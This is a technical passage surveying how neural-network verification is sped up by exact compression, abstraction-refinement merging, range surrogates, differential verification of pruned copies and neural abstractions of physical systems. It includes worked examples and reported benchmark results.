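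One of their examples suggests why a tree might be easier to verify than a network. A network with a single hidden ReLU gives three actions the scores 0.001, 0 and ReLU(x₁), and picks the action with the highest score. It therefore chooses action 1 if x₁ ≤ 0.001 and action 3 otherwise, a rule that a tree can express with one test. A solver needs an extra variable for the hidden neuron and several constraints tying it to x₁ to describe the network, but needs only x₁ to describe the tree.

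Chang and colleagues tested the idea on two standard control problems. In MountainCar, a weak car has to reach the top of a hill, and in CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright. Checking T steps in one query again requires unrolling, with T copies of the controller, so the query grows with T. For the simplest MountainCar controller, whose tree has three leaves, the solver exceeded its 60,000-second limit (almost 17 hours) beyond 38 steps with the network and beyond 64 with the tree. For CartPole, the solver failed on every controller beyond 10 steps.

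They had more success when they advanced only one or two steps at a time and enclosed all the states the system might have reached in a rectangle. Verification was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network on MountainCar, and up to twice as fast on CartPole. The rectangles can contain states that the system never reaches, so this analysis is an over-approximation even though the tree is exact. All the timings come from the researchers' own solver. They left a fuller comparison with leading verifiers to future work, so we don't know whether the tree would still be faster with a better tool.

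### Removing units that never switch

Over a limited range of inputs, some ReLUs always output zero, so we can delete them. Others always receive positive input and pass it through unchanged, so we can fold their weights into the next layer. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) turns these two operations into an algorithm and proves that the smaller network gives the same output for every input in that range.

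A rewrite that is exact only for a certain range of inputs may give different outputs from the original network outside that range. For example, if x is always between 0 and 1 in the network y = ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(−x), the first ReLU is always on and the second always off, so we can replace the whole network with y = x. But at x = −1, the replacement gives −1 and the original gives 2.

*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) gives an example of a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, five hidden ReLUs and two outputs. One ReLU is always off, three are always on, and one switches on or off depending on the input. The one that is always off can be removed. The three that are always on contribute a total of x₁ − x₂ + 1 to the first output and 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 to the second, so two ReLUs, one for each sum, can replace them. The first sum can fall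 to −1, which a ReLU would turn into zero, so the new network adds 1 before the ReLU and subtracts it afterwards. The new network has three hidden ReLUs and the same outputs.

How much of a network can be removed depends on its training and the range of inputs. Serra and colleagues tested their algorithm on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and allowed any pixel values as input. They could remove nothing from networks trained in the ordinary way. But when training included a mild penalty on large weights, networks with two hidden layers of 100 units shrank by about 15%, and were slightly more accurate than those trained without it. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) later removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from larger digit networks without loss of accuracy, in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*.

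Proving that a ReLU never switches is the slow part. Serra and colleagues also tried skipping the proof and assuming that any ReLU that didn't switch on the training data never would. Roughly 1% of those ReLUs switched on the test data, so a network compressed this way would no longer be an exact copy.

Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro (2022), in *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction*, write that lossless methods can remove or simplify only a minority of neurons. That fits these results, which cover all possible images, but much more can be removed if the range of inputs is small. Zhong and colleagues considered only slight changes to one image at a time, and their reduced networks were on average 10.6 times smaller than the originals. They identified removable ReLUs by computing fast bounds, a method that can miss some but never wrongly includes one that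 switches between active and inactive.

The rewrite also turns networks with branching connections into a plain sequence of layers, which more tools can read. The verifier VeriNet did not support two of the twelve networks in their original form, but proved 18 properties of the rewritten versions. The equivalence proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the outputs of the original and rewritten networks can differ very slightly.

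The gain in speed was much smaller than the reduction in size. α,β-CROWN ran about 1.5 times as fast on the reduced networks and proved 346 properties instead of 335, with a five-minute limit for each. Even on the largest network, which shrank from 286,820 ReLUs to about 7,200, it was only 2.5 times as fast. Zhong and colleagues attribute this partly to how the tool computes bounds, which depends less on network size than some other methods do. Another, more basic reason is probably that only ReLUs that can switch add to the number of cases. Removing the others makes each case faster to check but doesn't reduce the number of cases, and removing the ReLUs that do switch usually changes the function.

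## How can a smaller network be checked in place of a larger one?

Shrinking a network further than exact rewrites allow changes its output, but many proofs still work as long as the output always changes in the same direction. For example, to prove that an output never exceeds c, a verifier can check a smaller over-approximating network, whose output is never below the original's.

It is hard to know in advance how small this network can be. A very small one is quick to check, but its output may be so much too high that it passes c where the original doesn't. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, or CEGAR, starts with a coarse over-approximation and uses its failures to decide where to add detail. Researchers had long used the method on hand-written systems when Elboher and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. It is a loop:

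1. Merge units of the original to get a small over-approximating network.
2. Run a verifier on the small network. If it proves the property, the original has the property too, and the loop ends.
3. Otherwise the verifier returns a counterexample. Run the original on the same input. If the original also breaks the property, the counterexample is genuine and the loop ends.
4. If the original behaves correctly, the counterexample is spurious. Split one or more merged units again and return to step 2.

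The loop can't run forever if the verifier always finishes, because enough splits turn the small network back into the original. In that worst case, the analyst checks a series of smaller networks and then the original, which takes longer than checking the original alone.

### Replaying a counterexample

Step 3 needs only one run of the original, but rounding can make its result ambiguous. If an output is very close to the limit, two programs may disagree about whether the same input breaks the property. Earlier editions of the annual verification competition accepted counterexamples that missed the conditions by no more than a small tolerance. As a result, one tool could correctly prove a property while another earned points for a counterexample to a slightly different property.

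The 2026 rules described by Ladner and colleagues require a counterexample's input to meet its conditions exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input in a fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample doesn't count against another tool that reports a proof. The organisers' run also involves rounding, so the verdict on borderline cases depends on the software.

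Some over-approximations can show that a forbidden output might be possible without supplying an input to replay. Demarchi and Guidotti (2022) used one in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, keeping every unit but allowing each ReLU a triangle of possible values around its true graph. To find a matching input, they picked a forbidden output and repeatedly sampled a cloud of points, each time moving to the one whose output came closest. The input they found helped them choose which ReLUs to treat exactly in a second attempt. In their tests on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance networks, this brought no improvement over their earlier algorithm.

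### Which units can be merged?

Merging units must never lower the network's output. This is easy to ensure for a unit whose value pushes the output in only one direction, but many units push it both ways through different connections. Elboher and colleagues therefore first split units into copies. They work backwards from the output and label each copy *increasing* if raising its value raises the output, or *decreasing* if raising its value lowers it.

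Suppose a unit has three outgoing connections: one of weight 2 to an increasing unit, one of weight 4 to a decreasing unit, and one of weight −1 to an increasing unit. Raising the unit's value raises the output through the first connection and lowers it through the other two. The method replaces the unit with copies that have the same incoming weights and divides the outgoing connections among them, which leaves the network's output unchanged. It groups connections by both the sign of their weight and their effect on the output, so this unit needs three copies, one per connection. There are four possible combinations of sign and effect, so the number of hidden units can grow up to fourfold.

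The method can then merge any two units of the same class in the same layer:

- Each incoming weight of the merged unit is the larger of the two old weights if the units are increasing, and the smaller if they are decreasing.
- Each outgoing weight is the sum of the two old weights.

A ReLU layer never outputs negative values, so increasing a weight in the next layer cannot lower the sum. The value of a merged increasing unit is therefore at least as high as that of either unit it replaces. Its outgoing weights are the sums of theirs, so its value stands in for both. The value of a merged decreasing unit is no higher than that of either unit it replaces, which also pushes the output up. The network's inputs may be negative, but the analyst can shift their range to start at zero and adjust the biases to compensate. Performing all possible merges leaves at most four units in each hidden layer.

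### A worked example

Elboher and colleagues illustrate merging on a network with two non-negative inputs and three increasing units:

v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), v₂ = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), v₃ = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂),

y = 5v₁ + 3v₂ + 4v₃.

At the input (1, 0) the units have the values 1, 4 and 2, so y = 5 + 12 + 8 = 25. To merge v₁ and v₂, we take the larger weight for each input, which gives 4 and −1, and add the outgoing weights to get 8. The new network computes

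y = 8·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂),

which is 32 + 8 = 40 at (1, 0). Merging v₃ as well gives y = 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), or 48.

Suppose both inputs can be anything from 0 to 1. In every version, raising x₁ never lowers the output and raising x₂ never raises it, so the output is highest at (1, 0). Its value there is also the lowest limit that a verifier could prove for that version:

| Network | Hidden units | Output at (1, 0) | Limits it can prove |
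|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 25 | 25 or more |
| v₁ and v₃ merged | 2 | 30 | 30 or more |
| v₂ and v₃ merged | 2 | 33 | 33 or more |
| v₁ and v₂ merged | 2 | 40 | 40 or more |
| All three merged | 1 | 48 | 48 or more |

If the output has to stay at or below 50, checking the single-unit network is enough. If the limit is 35, that network yields the counterexample (1, 0), where its output is 48. The original network outputs 25 for the same input, so the counterexample is spurious and the method has to split a unit off. If the limit were 20, running that input through the original network would confirm a genuine violation.

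To choose the unit to split off, Elboher and colleagues compare each original unit with the merged one. They multiply the difference between their values at the spurious counterexample by the difference between their incoming weights, and take the highest result over all incoming connections. For v₁ this is 3 × 3 = 9, for v₃ it is 2 × 2 = 4, and for v₂ it is 0. Splitting off v₁ leaves v₂ and v₃ merged and lowers the output to 33, which is enough to prove the limit of 35.

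The rule doesn't always make the best choice, though. Splitting off v₂ would have brought the output down to 30. The rule gives v₂ a score of zero because the merged unit has the same weights as v₂, but v₂ is what keeps those weights so high. With a limit of 31, following the rule would lead back to the original network, while splitting off v₂ would have proved at once that the output stays within the limit. A poor choice makes the check take longer but can't produce a false proof.

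### Mixed results on ACAS Xu

Elboher and colleagues added their method to Marabou, a verifier that splits ReLUs into cases, and compared the combination with Marabou alone. They gave each tool 20 hours per query. In the first test, they checked two properties for each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. In the second, they ran 900 robustness queries to check whether changing the inputs by at most 0.1 could make the second-best turning advisory overtake the best.

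| | Marabou alone | Marabou with merging |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, of 90 property queries | 35 | 58 |
| Median time on those both solved | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| Average size of the network that settled the query | 310 nodes | 385 nodes |
| Solved, of 900 robustness queries | 893 | 805 |
| Median time on those both solved | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |
| Average size of the network that settled the query | 310 nodes | 104.4 nodes |

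On the robustness queries, merging made most answers almost instant, but it solved 88 fewer queries than Marabou alone, which also solved every query that merging did. The average of 104.4 nodes covers only the queries that merging finished, and the others may well have needed larger networks.

More surprisingly, the "smaller" networks in the first test averaged 385 nodes, which made them larger than the original. The initial splitting can turn 300 hidden units into as many as 1,200, and merging didn't always make up for that growth. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were still easier to verify because many of the original's neurons remained merged.

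Merging as far as possible and then refining was almost always faster than stopping as soon as the small network broke the property on one of a set of sample inputs. They had expected stopping early to be faster. The reason may be that Marabou could check the very coarse networks so quickly.

### Keeping more precision

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, reduced the initial growth in network size by showing that units need sorting only by their effect on the output, not also by the sign of their weights. The unit with outgoing weights 2, 4 and −1 then needs two copies instead of three, and the network at most doubles in size.

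Their tool, NARv, can also *freeze* a unit by replacing it with a constant. The constant is an upper bound on the unit's value if the unit is increasing, and a lower bound if it is decreasing. The tool adds the constant's contribution to the biases of the next layer and deletes the unit. In the worked example, v₁ never exceeds 1, so freezing it gives y = 5 + 3v₂ + 4v₃. The highest output is still 25, so freezing v₁ loses no precision for this property, whereas merging v₁ with either of the other units raised the highest output to at least 30.

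Freezing works badly when units can't all be high at once. In the earlier network y = ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, freezing either unit at its upper bound of 1 raises the highest output from 2 to 3. At each step, NARv estimates the loss from merging and from freezing, and uses the one with the smaller estimated loss.

Liu and colleagues also found that the order of the steps affects the resulting network. Suppose units a and b feed units c and d in the next layer, and all four units are increasing. The weights from a to c and from b to d are 1, and the other two are 0. Merging a with b and then c with d gives a weight of 1 between the two merged units, while the opposite order gives 2. Both merged networks over-approximate the original, but undoing merges in an arbitrary order may produce a network that does not. NARv therefore records which steps depend on which, and reverses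 a step only when no remaining step depends on it.

Liu and colleagues compared NARv with the earlier merging method on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries at each of four sizes of input change, with a limit of one hour per query. At the smallest size, 0.01, the two methods performed about equally well. At 0.04, NARv solved 886 queries, while the earlier method solved 327 when it stopped merging early and 233 when it merged fully. On the queries they solved, NARv's networks had 210 to 271 hidden units on average and the earlier method's had 684 to 887, compared with 300 in the original networks.

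The earlier method did much worse here than its designers had reported, and stopping early now worked better than merging fully. The queries were probably harder than those used by Elboher and colleagues, who had picked inputs for which the best advisory led by a wide margin. They had also allowed 20 hours. The comparison leaves out Marabou on its own, so it doesn't show whether NARv is worth using on ACAS Xu.

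Liu and colleagues tested verifiers with and without NARv on two image classifiers, allowing ten hours per query. On handwritten digits with the smallest image changes, NARv with Marabou took 100 seconds on average, compared with 60 for Marabou alone. With the largest changes, it solved 20 of 25 queries, while Marabou alone solved 7. On small colour photographs, it solved 34 of 48 queries, while Marabou alone solved 16. Another verifier, Planet, could solve all the digit queries without NARv, but adding NARv cut the average time by more than half at every size of change.

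Another way to keep precision is to adjust the limit along with the network. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) computes a number d such that the small network's output is always at least d above the original's. If the small network stays at or below c + d, the original must therefore stay at or below c. In the worked example, suppose x₂ is fixed at 0 and x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1. The original outputs 25x₁ and the single-unit network outputs 48x₁, so the gap is at least 11.5. The single-unit network's output is at most 48, so the adjustment lowers the limit that can be proved for the original from 48 to 36.5.

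### Reusing work after a split

Each time the loop splits a merged unit, the verifier normally restarts its search, although the new network is almost the same as the last one. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, showed how to reuse part of the earlier search.

Suppose the verifier has shown that the small network has no counterexample in which a merged increasing unit m is active, meaning that its ReLU receives a positive input. The verifier did find a counterexample with m inactive, but it is spurious, so the method splits m into v₁ and v₂. The refined network can't have a counterexample in which v₁ and v₂ are both active. If it did, the same input would also make m active, since m's weights are at least as large, and the small network's output would be at least as high. That input would then be a counterexample with m active, which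 the verifier had ruled out. So once the verifier assumes that v₁ is active, it can take v₂ to be inactive without checking the case where both are active.

This shortcut works only when the assumptions about the other units, including those in later layers, match in both searches. On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, it reduced the number of timeouts from 125 to 102 and the number of search states by 21.5%. It was faster than the version without reuse on 188 queries and slower on 119. The bookkeeping took nearly 10% of the running time. The shortcut also requires changes inside the verifier, whereas the basic loop can use any verifier that returns counterexamples.

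### Cutting connections in image networks

In the convolutional layers common in image recognition, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) uses these sparse connections to shrink the network. Its tool, CNN-Abs, computes bounds on some of the units in one layer, cuts the connections leading into them, and treats them as extra inputs that can take any value within the bounds. It can then delete every earlier unit that no longer has a path to the output. In a fully connected network this would remove very little, because most earlier units would still reach the output by another route.

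The cut discards the links between units that depend on the same input. In one example, two branches always cancel, so the output is always 0. After CNN-Abs disconnects one branch, the output can reach 2. When a counterexample is spurious, CNN-Abs reconnects some of the units. Ostrovsky and colleagues tried five rules for choosing which units to reconnect first, along with a random order, and the choice made little difference.

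In tests on three digit-recognition networks with 2,719 to 4,636 units and a one-hour limit per query, CNN-Abs solved 1.13 times as many queries as Marabou alone. On the queries that both solved, its average running time was 15.7% lower. The gain came almost entirely from properties that hold, including 61 that Marabou could not settle in time. When a property was false, CNN-Abs often had to restore the whole network before it found a genuine counterexample. This kind of surrogate is therefore more useful for proving that a property holds than for finding faults.

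### Surrogates that return a range

All the merging described so far moves the output in one direction, so the units need sorting. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, avoid the sorting by having the smaller network return a range that contains the original's output. They look for units with similar bounds over the inputs being checked. Suppose three such units have the bounds [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and connect to the output with weights 1, 1 and −5. Together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. The method deletes all three and adds that interval to the output's bias.

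The method doesn't require copying any units first, and it works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid as well as for ReLUs. Ladner and Althoff report that it can shrink networks to a fraction of their size and cut verification time to a similar degree. But the bounds hold only for the chosen range of inputs, so a new range needs a new surrogate.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses these surrogates to find a *sufficient explanation* for a classifier's decision, which is a set of input features that fixes the decision however the other features vary within a stated range. In the paper's example, a network given the input (0, 1, 1) scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46. If only the first feature varies, from 0 to 1, class 1 scores between 15 and 22 and class 2 between 46 and 55. Class 2 always scores higher, so the second and third features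 are a sufficient explanation.

An explanation that is sufficient for the surrogate is also sufficient for the original. It may include features that the original doesn't need, because the surrogate's loose ranges can make a feature seem necessary when it isn't. As refinement makes the surrogate more precise, the explanation shrinks. An analyst can stop refining at any point and still have a valid explanation, though perhaps not a minimal one.

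### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers are complicated programs and can contain bugs. A counterexample is easy to check, but users have to trust a bare answer of "proved". Some verifiers therefore also produce a proof that a simpler, independent program can check. Marabou's proofs are trees that follow its case splits, and they can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A smaller network should lead to a smaller proof, but existing proof-producing tools didn't cover the step from the smaller network back to the original.

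In their 2025 paper on proof production, Elboher and colleagues set out how to supply it for the range-returning surrogates. Marabou proves that the surrogate is safe. (Its input format has no intervals for biases, so they write each one as a pair of inequalities, or as an extra input with an upper and a lower bound.) A separate proof then establishes that the surrogate over-approximates the original, one layer at a time:

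- It starts from a copy of the original in which every bias has an added interval of zero width. This copy returns exactly the original's output.
- For each merge, the checker confirms that the remaining weights are the old ones with the right rows and columns deleted, and that the new interval equals the deleted units' weights multiplied by their bounds.
- Each merge can only widen the range of outputs, so the final range must still contain the original's output.

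These checks are mostly simple arithmetic, which the checker can do without rounding. The checker doesn't need to decide which units to merge or repeat the search for a good surrogate. To save time, the procedure first runs a fast verifier that produces no proofs, and attempts both proofs only once that verifier reports that the surrogate is safe. If either attempt fails, the procedure refines the surrogate and tries again.

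The 2025 paper presents a design with a small worked example. Elboher and colleagues left implementing the design and measuring proof size and checking time for later work.

### How large are these networks?

The ACAS Xu networks have 310 nodes, and the two image classifiers in the NARv experiments have 1,306 and 3,682. Most of the classifiers' nodes are input pixels, and only 512 and 600 are hidden units. The classifiers have about 270,000 and 360,000 parameters. The convolutional networks are the largest in these experiments, with up to 4,636 units. Liu and colleagues described recurrent networks as an open problem for this approach.

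Other verifiers have since handled much larger networks without merging units. The 2026 competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on the units' values and splits cases where the bounds are too loose. It can handle the 138-million-parameter image classifier mentioned earlier. Marabou and Planet, which merging sped up in these experiments, did not compete.

Merging might also speed up the leading verifiers, which are based on bounds, but Liu and colleagues did not test it with verifiers of this kind. The gain could be modest, since the exact reductions in the last section shrank the networks far more than they sped up α,β-CROWN. Merging can remove ReLUs that switch between active and inactive, which those reductions could not, but every spurious counterexample requires another run of the verifier.

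## How far can a compressed or deployed copy drift from the network that was checked?

The merged networks in the last section err in a known direction, so a proof about the output's upper limit still holds for the original network. Engineers who shrink a network to save memory or power rarely control the direction of the error. They may delete units or connections (pruning), store the weights with fewer digits (quantisation), or train a smaller network to imitate the larger one (distillation). Manino and colleagues note that such methods generally don't guarantee how large the error can be, and that people judge them by how much accuracy the network loses.

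A more useful guarantee is that the two networks' outputs differ by at most ε on every allowed input. Because this relation is symmetric, an analyst can check a small network and draw conclusions about the large one, or check the large one and draw conclusions about the small copy that will run.

### Merging units that are nearly alike

Prabhakar's exact method merges units only if they have equal biases and equal total incoming weights from each group in the previous layer. The approximate version, a *δ-bisimulation*, lets two units with the same activation function share a group if each of these values differs by at most δ. The merged unit copies its bias and incoming totals from members of the group, and different choices of members give slightly different networks.

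There may also be no single best grouping. Suppose one input feeds three units with weights 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. With δ = 0.2, we can merge the first two or the last two, but not all three, because 0.8 and 1.2 differ by 0.4.

Each layer of the smaller network has two sources of error. The values arriving from the previous layer may already be off by up to ε, and the merged weights and biases may be off by up to δ. Prabhakar bounds the error leaving the layer by

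ε′ = aε + b, where a = L·n·‖W‖∞ and b = L·(g·‖v‖∞ + 1)·δ.

Here n is the number of units in the previous layer, g is the number of groups they form, and ‖v‖∞ is the largest absolute value among their outputs. L limits how steeply the activation function can rise, and is 1 for a ReLU. ‖W‖∞ is the largest single weight in absolute value. (Elsewhere the same symbol often means the largest row sum of a matrix.)

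For example, take a network with four inputs and ten ReLUs in each hidden layer, which merge into four groups. Suppose that no weight exceeds 0.5, no value in either network exceeds 1, and δ is 0.01. Then a = 10 × 0.5 = 5 and b = (4 × 1 + 1) × 0.01 = 0.05. Both networks receive the same input, so the error starts at zero and the bound grows as follows:

| Hidden layer | Bound from ε′ = aε + b | Bound from the whole-network theorem |
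|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 5.55 |
| 4 | 7.80 | 55.55 |
| 5 | 39.05 | 555.55 |

The last column is larger because Prabhakar's theorem for a whole network doubles the incoming error at every layer, which gives a bound of ((2a)ᵏ − 1)·b/(2a − 1) after k layers. (The paper prints 2/a where its own derivation gives 2a.)

All the hidden values in this example lie between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 1, and the bound is useless from the third layer on. To bring it down to 0.1 after five layers, even with the gentler formula, δ would have to be about 0.000026, and few units are likely to be that similar. The true error is probably much smaller than the bound, which assumes that every weight is as large as the largest one and that all the errors add up in the same direction. Prabhakar ran no experiments, so we don't know how much smaller it is on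 real networks.

### Subtracting one network from the other

Xiang and Shao bound the difference between the outputs directly. They place the two networks side by side, feed both the same input, and add a final layer that subtracts one output from the other. If one network has fewer layers, they pad it with layers that pass its values on unchanged. The result is an ordinary feedforward network, so a standard tool can compute a range for its output. The largest absolute value in that range is ε.

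Suppose the original computes y = 0.98·ReLU(x) + 2.03·ReLU(−x), and a copy with rounded weights computes y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. The combined network outputs −0.02·ReLU(x) + 0.03·ReLU(−x). This is always between −0.02 and 0.03, so ε is 0.03.

Under the *margin rule*, the original meets a limit if the surrogate meets it with at least ε to spare. Here, the rounded copy's output never exceeds 2.

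- If the limit is 2.05, the copy has 0.05 to spare. This is more than 0.03, so the original must also stay within the limit.
- If the limit is 2.02, the copy has only 0.02 to spare, so the rule can't settle the matter. The original does in fact break this limit, because its output is 2.03 at x = −1.

The rule can also fail to show that the original is safe when it is. If x is between 0 and 1, ε is 0.02 and the copy's output never exceeds 1. With a limit of 1.01, the copy's margin is only 0.01, which is less than ε, so the rule fails even though the original's output never exceeds 0.98.

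Xiang and Shao tried this on 27 of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. They replaced each network's six hidden layers of 50 units with two layers of 10, and computed values of ε from 0.0013 to 0.1838. Using the margin rule, they proved that 18 of the originals satisfied one safety property. The rule was inconclusive for the other nine, and direct checks showed that six of them were safe and three were unsafe. Among the 24 safe networks, the rule worked for the closer copies, with ε of 0.0254 or less, and failed for those with ε of 0.0369 or more.

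Checking all the original networks directly took 2,238 seconds. Checking the small networks took about 13 seconds in total, but nine of the originals still needed a direct check, which took 1,792 seconds, so the overall saving is about 19%. The published timings don't separately list the time spent computing ε, which requires analysing a combined network that contains the whole original. The method makes most sense if the analyst can reuse one ε for many properties over the same range of inputs.

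### Tracking the difference layer by layer

The combined network's output can be hard to bound if the verifier treats the network's two halves separately. In the example above, the original's output is between 0 and 2.03 and the copy's is between 0 and 2. From those ranges alone, the difference could be anything from −2 to 2.03. This calculation doesn't account for both networks receiving the same x.

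*Differential verification* instead bounds the difference at every layer. If the two networks compute W₁v₁ + b₁ and W₂v₂ + b₂ before the activation function, the difference is

W₁(v₁ − v₂) + (W₁ − W₂)v₂ + (b₁ − b₂).

All three terms are small if the networks have similar weights and the incoming values are close. Paulsen and colleagues introduced this approach in *ReluDiff* (2020) and followed it with a faster tool, NeuroDiff.

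*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeryDiff, a tool that uses *zonotopes*. A zonotope describes each value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. If two values both equal 3 + u, for example, their difference is exactly 0, whereas subtracting the range 2 to 4 from itself would give −2 to 2. VeryDiff keeps one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference, which starts at zero. ReLUs that may switch on or off add approximation error. If the final bound is too loose, the tool splits the input range in half and tries again. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates the benefit with two identical networks, where the tracked difference stays exactly zero but analysing each network separately accumulates error.

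Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with other tools on pruned networks, with a limit of two minutes per query. In 306 ACAS Xu queries, pruning had removed 5 to 30% of the units, and the copy's outputs had to stay within 0.05 of the original's. In 701 queries on a digit classifier with 200 hidden units, pruning had removed 5% of the units, and ε was 1.

| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved | ACAS Xu: counterexamples | Digits: proved | Digits: counterexamples |
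|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |

Half of the ACAS Xu queries had counterexamples, so pruning often moved an output by more than 0.05 somewhere in the allowed range. On the ACAS Xu queries both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically about 15 times as fast as α,β-CROWN. However, every tool ran on a single processor thread. α,β-CROWN can also use graphics processors, and the comparison doesn't show how fast it would be with them.

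Tracking the difference mattered less for the ACAS Xu result than for the digit classifier. When Teuber and colleagues switched it off, VeryDiff still proved 149 of the ACAS Xu queries, but the number of proofs on the digit classifier fell from 352 to 23.

The largest networks in these tests had three layers of 1,024 ReLUs. They were part of a set of 1,089 digit queries that required only one of the outputs to stay close. VeryDiff proved 457 of these queries and NeuroDiff proved 410. Copies that engineers train further after pruning are harder to verify because training changes many more weights. On 3,200 queries about such copies, VeryDiff proved 484 and found counterexamples to 310, leaving about three quarters unresolved.

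### When only the decision has to match

For a classifier, users may care only that both networks choose the same class. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference between the networks did not help prove this. On two sets of digit queries, VeryDiff proved slightly fewer properties with tracking than without it (885 against 895, and 1,401 against 1,433). A bound on the difference can't rule out a change of class when the original network's two highest scores are almost tied, so the extra calculation only adds time.

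They therefore proposed requiring agreement only where the original is confident. Classifiers commonly turn their scores z into confidences with the softmax function, which divides e^(zᵢ) by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all classes. If class i has a confidence of at least p, then (1 − p)·e^(zᵢ) is at least p·e^(zⱼ) for every other class j, and so

zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(p/(1 − p)).

A confidence of 90% thus guarantees a lead of about 2.2, and 99% guarantees about 4.6. By the margin rule, if no score in the copy differs from the original's by more than 1.09, a lead of 2.2 can't disappear, so both networks must choose the same class.

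The researchers tested this on classifiers for particle jets, which physicists at CERN might run on fast custom hardware. The networks had only 40 to 160 hidden units, but the queries covered broad ranges of inputs instead of small changes to one example. Of the 1,600 queries, VeryDiff proved 77 and found counterexamples to 1,427, while α,β-CROWN proved 18. Many of the failures are unsurprising because the accuracy of some pruned copies had fallen from about 75% to between 33% and 56%.

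The strength of the proofs also varied. For one network, VeryDiff took 300 seconds to prove that a copy with 10% of its units removed agreed with the original wherever the original was at least 90% confident. For three other networks, it could prove agreement only where the original was at least 99.99999% confident, which may be true of very few inputs. Any such guarantee depends on how well the original's confidence indicates when its answers matter.

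### Networks that stand in for physical systems

Sometimes the original is a set of equations and the network is the surrogate. For example, suppose a water tank has a constant inflow and an outflow that depends on pressure, so that its water level x changes at the rate 1.5 − √x. An engineer may want to prove that the level never enters a dangerous range, but nonlinear equations of this kind are difficult to analyse exactly.

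In *Neural Abstractions* (2022), Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe trained a small ReLU network N to approximate the rate of change f, then used a solver to prove that its error never exceeds ε in the region of interest. If the solver found a point where the error was larger, they added that point to the training data and tried again.

A bound on the rate of change is not a bound on where the system ends up. If a rate is wrong by 0.01 per second, the position can be wrong by 1 after 100 seconds, or by far more if the system amplifies small differences. Abate and colleagues deal with this by adding a disturbance d to the surrogate:

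rate of change = N(x) + d, where d can take any value of size at most ε at any moment.

Every path of the real system is also a path of this surrogate, because we can set d to f(x) − N(x) at each moment. The surrogate is therefore an over-approximation, so a proof that it never reaches a dangerous state also holds for the real system.

Because N consists of flat pieces, Abate and colleagues could pass the resulting system to SpaceEx, a tool for systems that switch between linear rules. They proved safety for six systems with networks of 10 to 28 ReLUs, in 19 to 308 seconds. Flow*, an established tool that works on the equations directly, was faster on two of the systems (1.3 seconds versus 215 in one case) but could not finish the other four.

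The slow step was proving the error bound. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, sped it up by dividing the region into boxes. In each box they replaced f with a linear function with a proven error limit, then used Marabou to check whether the network stayed close enough. If the linear function was too crude, they split the box in half. On nine systems, they certified networks with three layers of 64 ReLUs in 3 to 193 seconds each. The earlier method, which uses the solver dReal, finished only two of the nine within an hour, although it was faster on some smaller networks.

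They also applied the method to compression. They trained a network with 4,205,571 parameters to predict the Lorenz system, a set of three chaotic equations, and then trained a network with 66,947 parameters to imitate it. Proving that the two networks' outputs stay within 0.6 of each other took 89 hours on a desktop computer and required checking 3.5 million boxes. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and these networks have only three. An image classifier with hundreds of inputs could be much harder to check, even with far fewer parameters.

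Another of their experiments shows why a low average error can't replace a proved bound. The network predicts 50 steps of a simple system, and its mean squared error on validation data was only 0.002. The method certified an error of at most 0.1 over 97.2% of the input region, but found 1,955 counterexamples in the rest. This result also shows where the surrogate is reliable, which a single yes-or-no answer would not.

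### Rounding and the order of addition

Even without compression, the network that runs on a computer differs slightly from the exact one that most verifiers analyse, because computers round after each operation. Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of the operations.

A computer that keeps three significant digits can get different answers when it adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, depending on the order. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1 and then 101, which is correct. If it starts with 100, the first step gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100. The same happens at the next two steps, so the final answer is 100. Real computers keep many more digits, but the order of addition can change their results in the same way.

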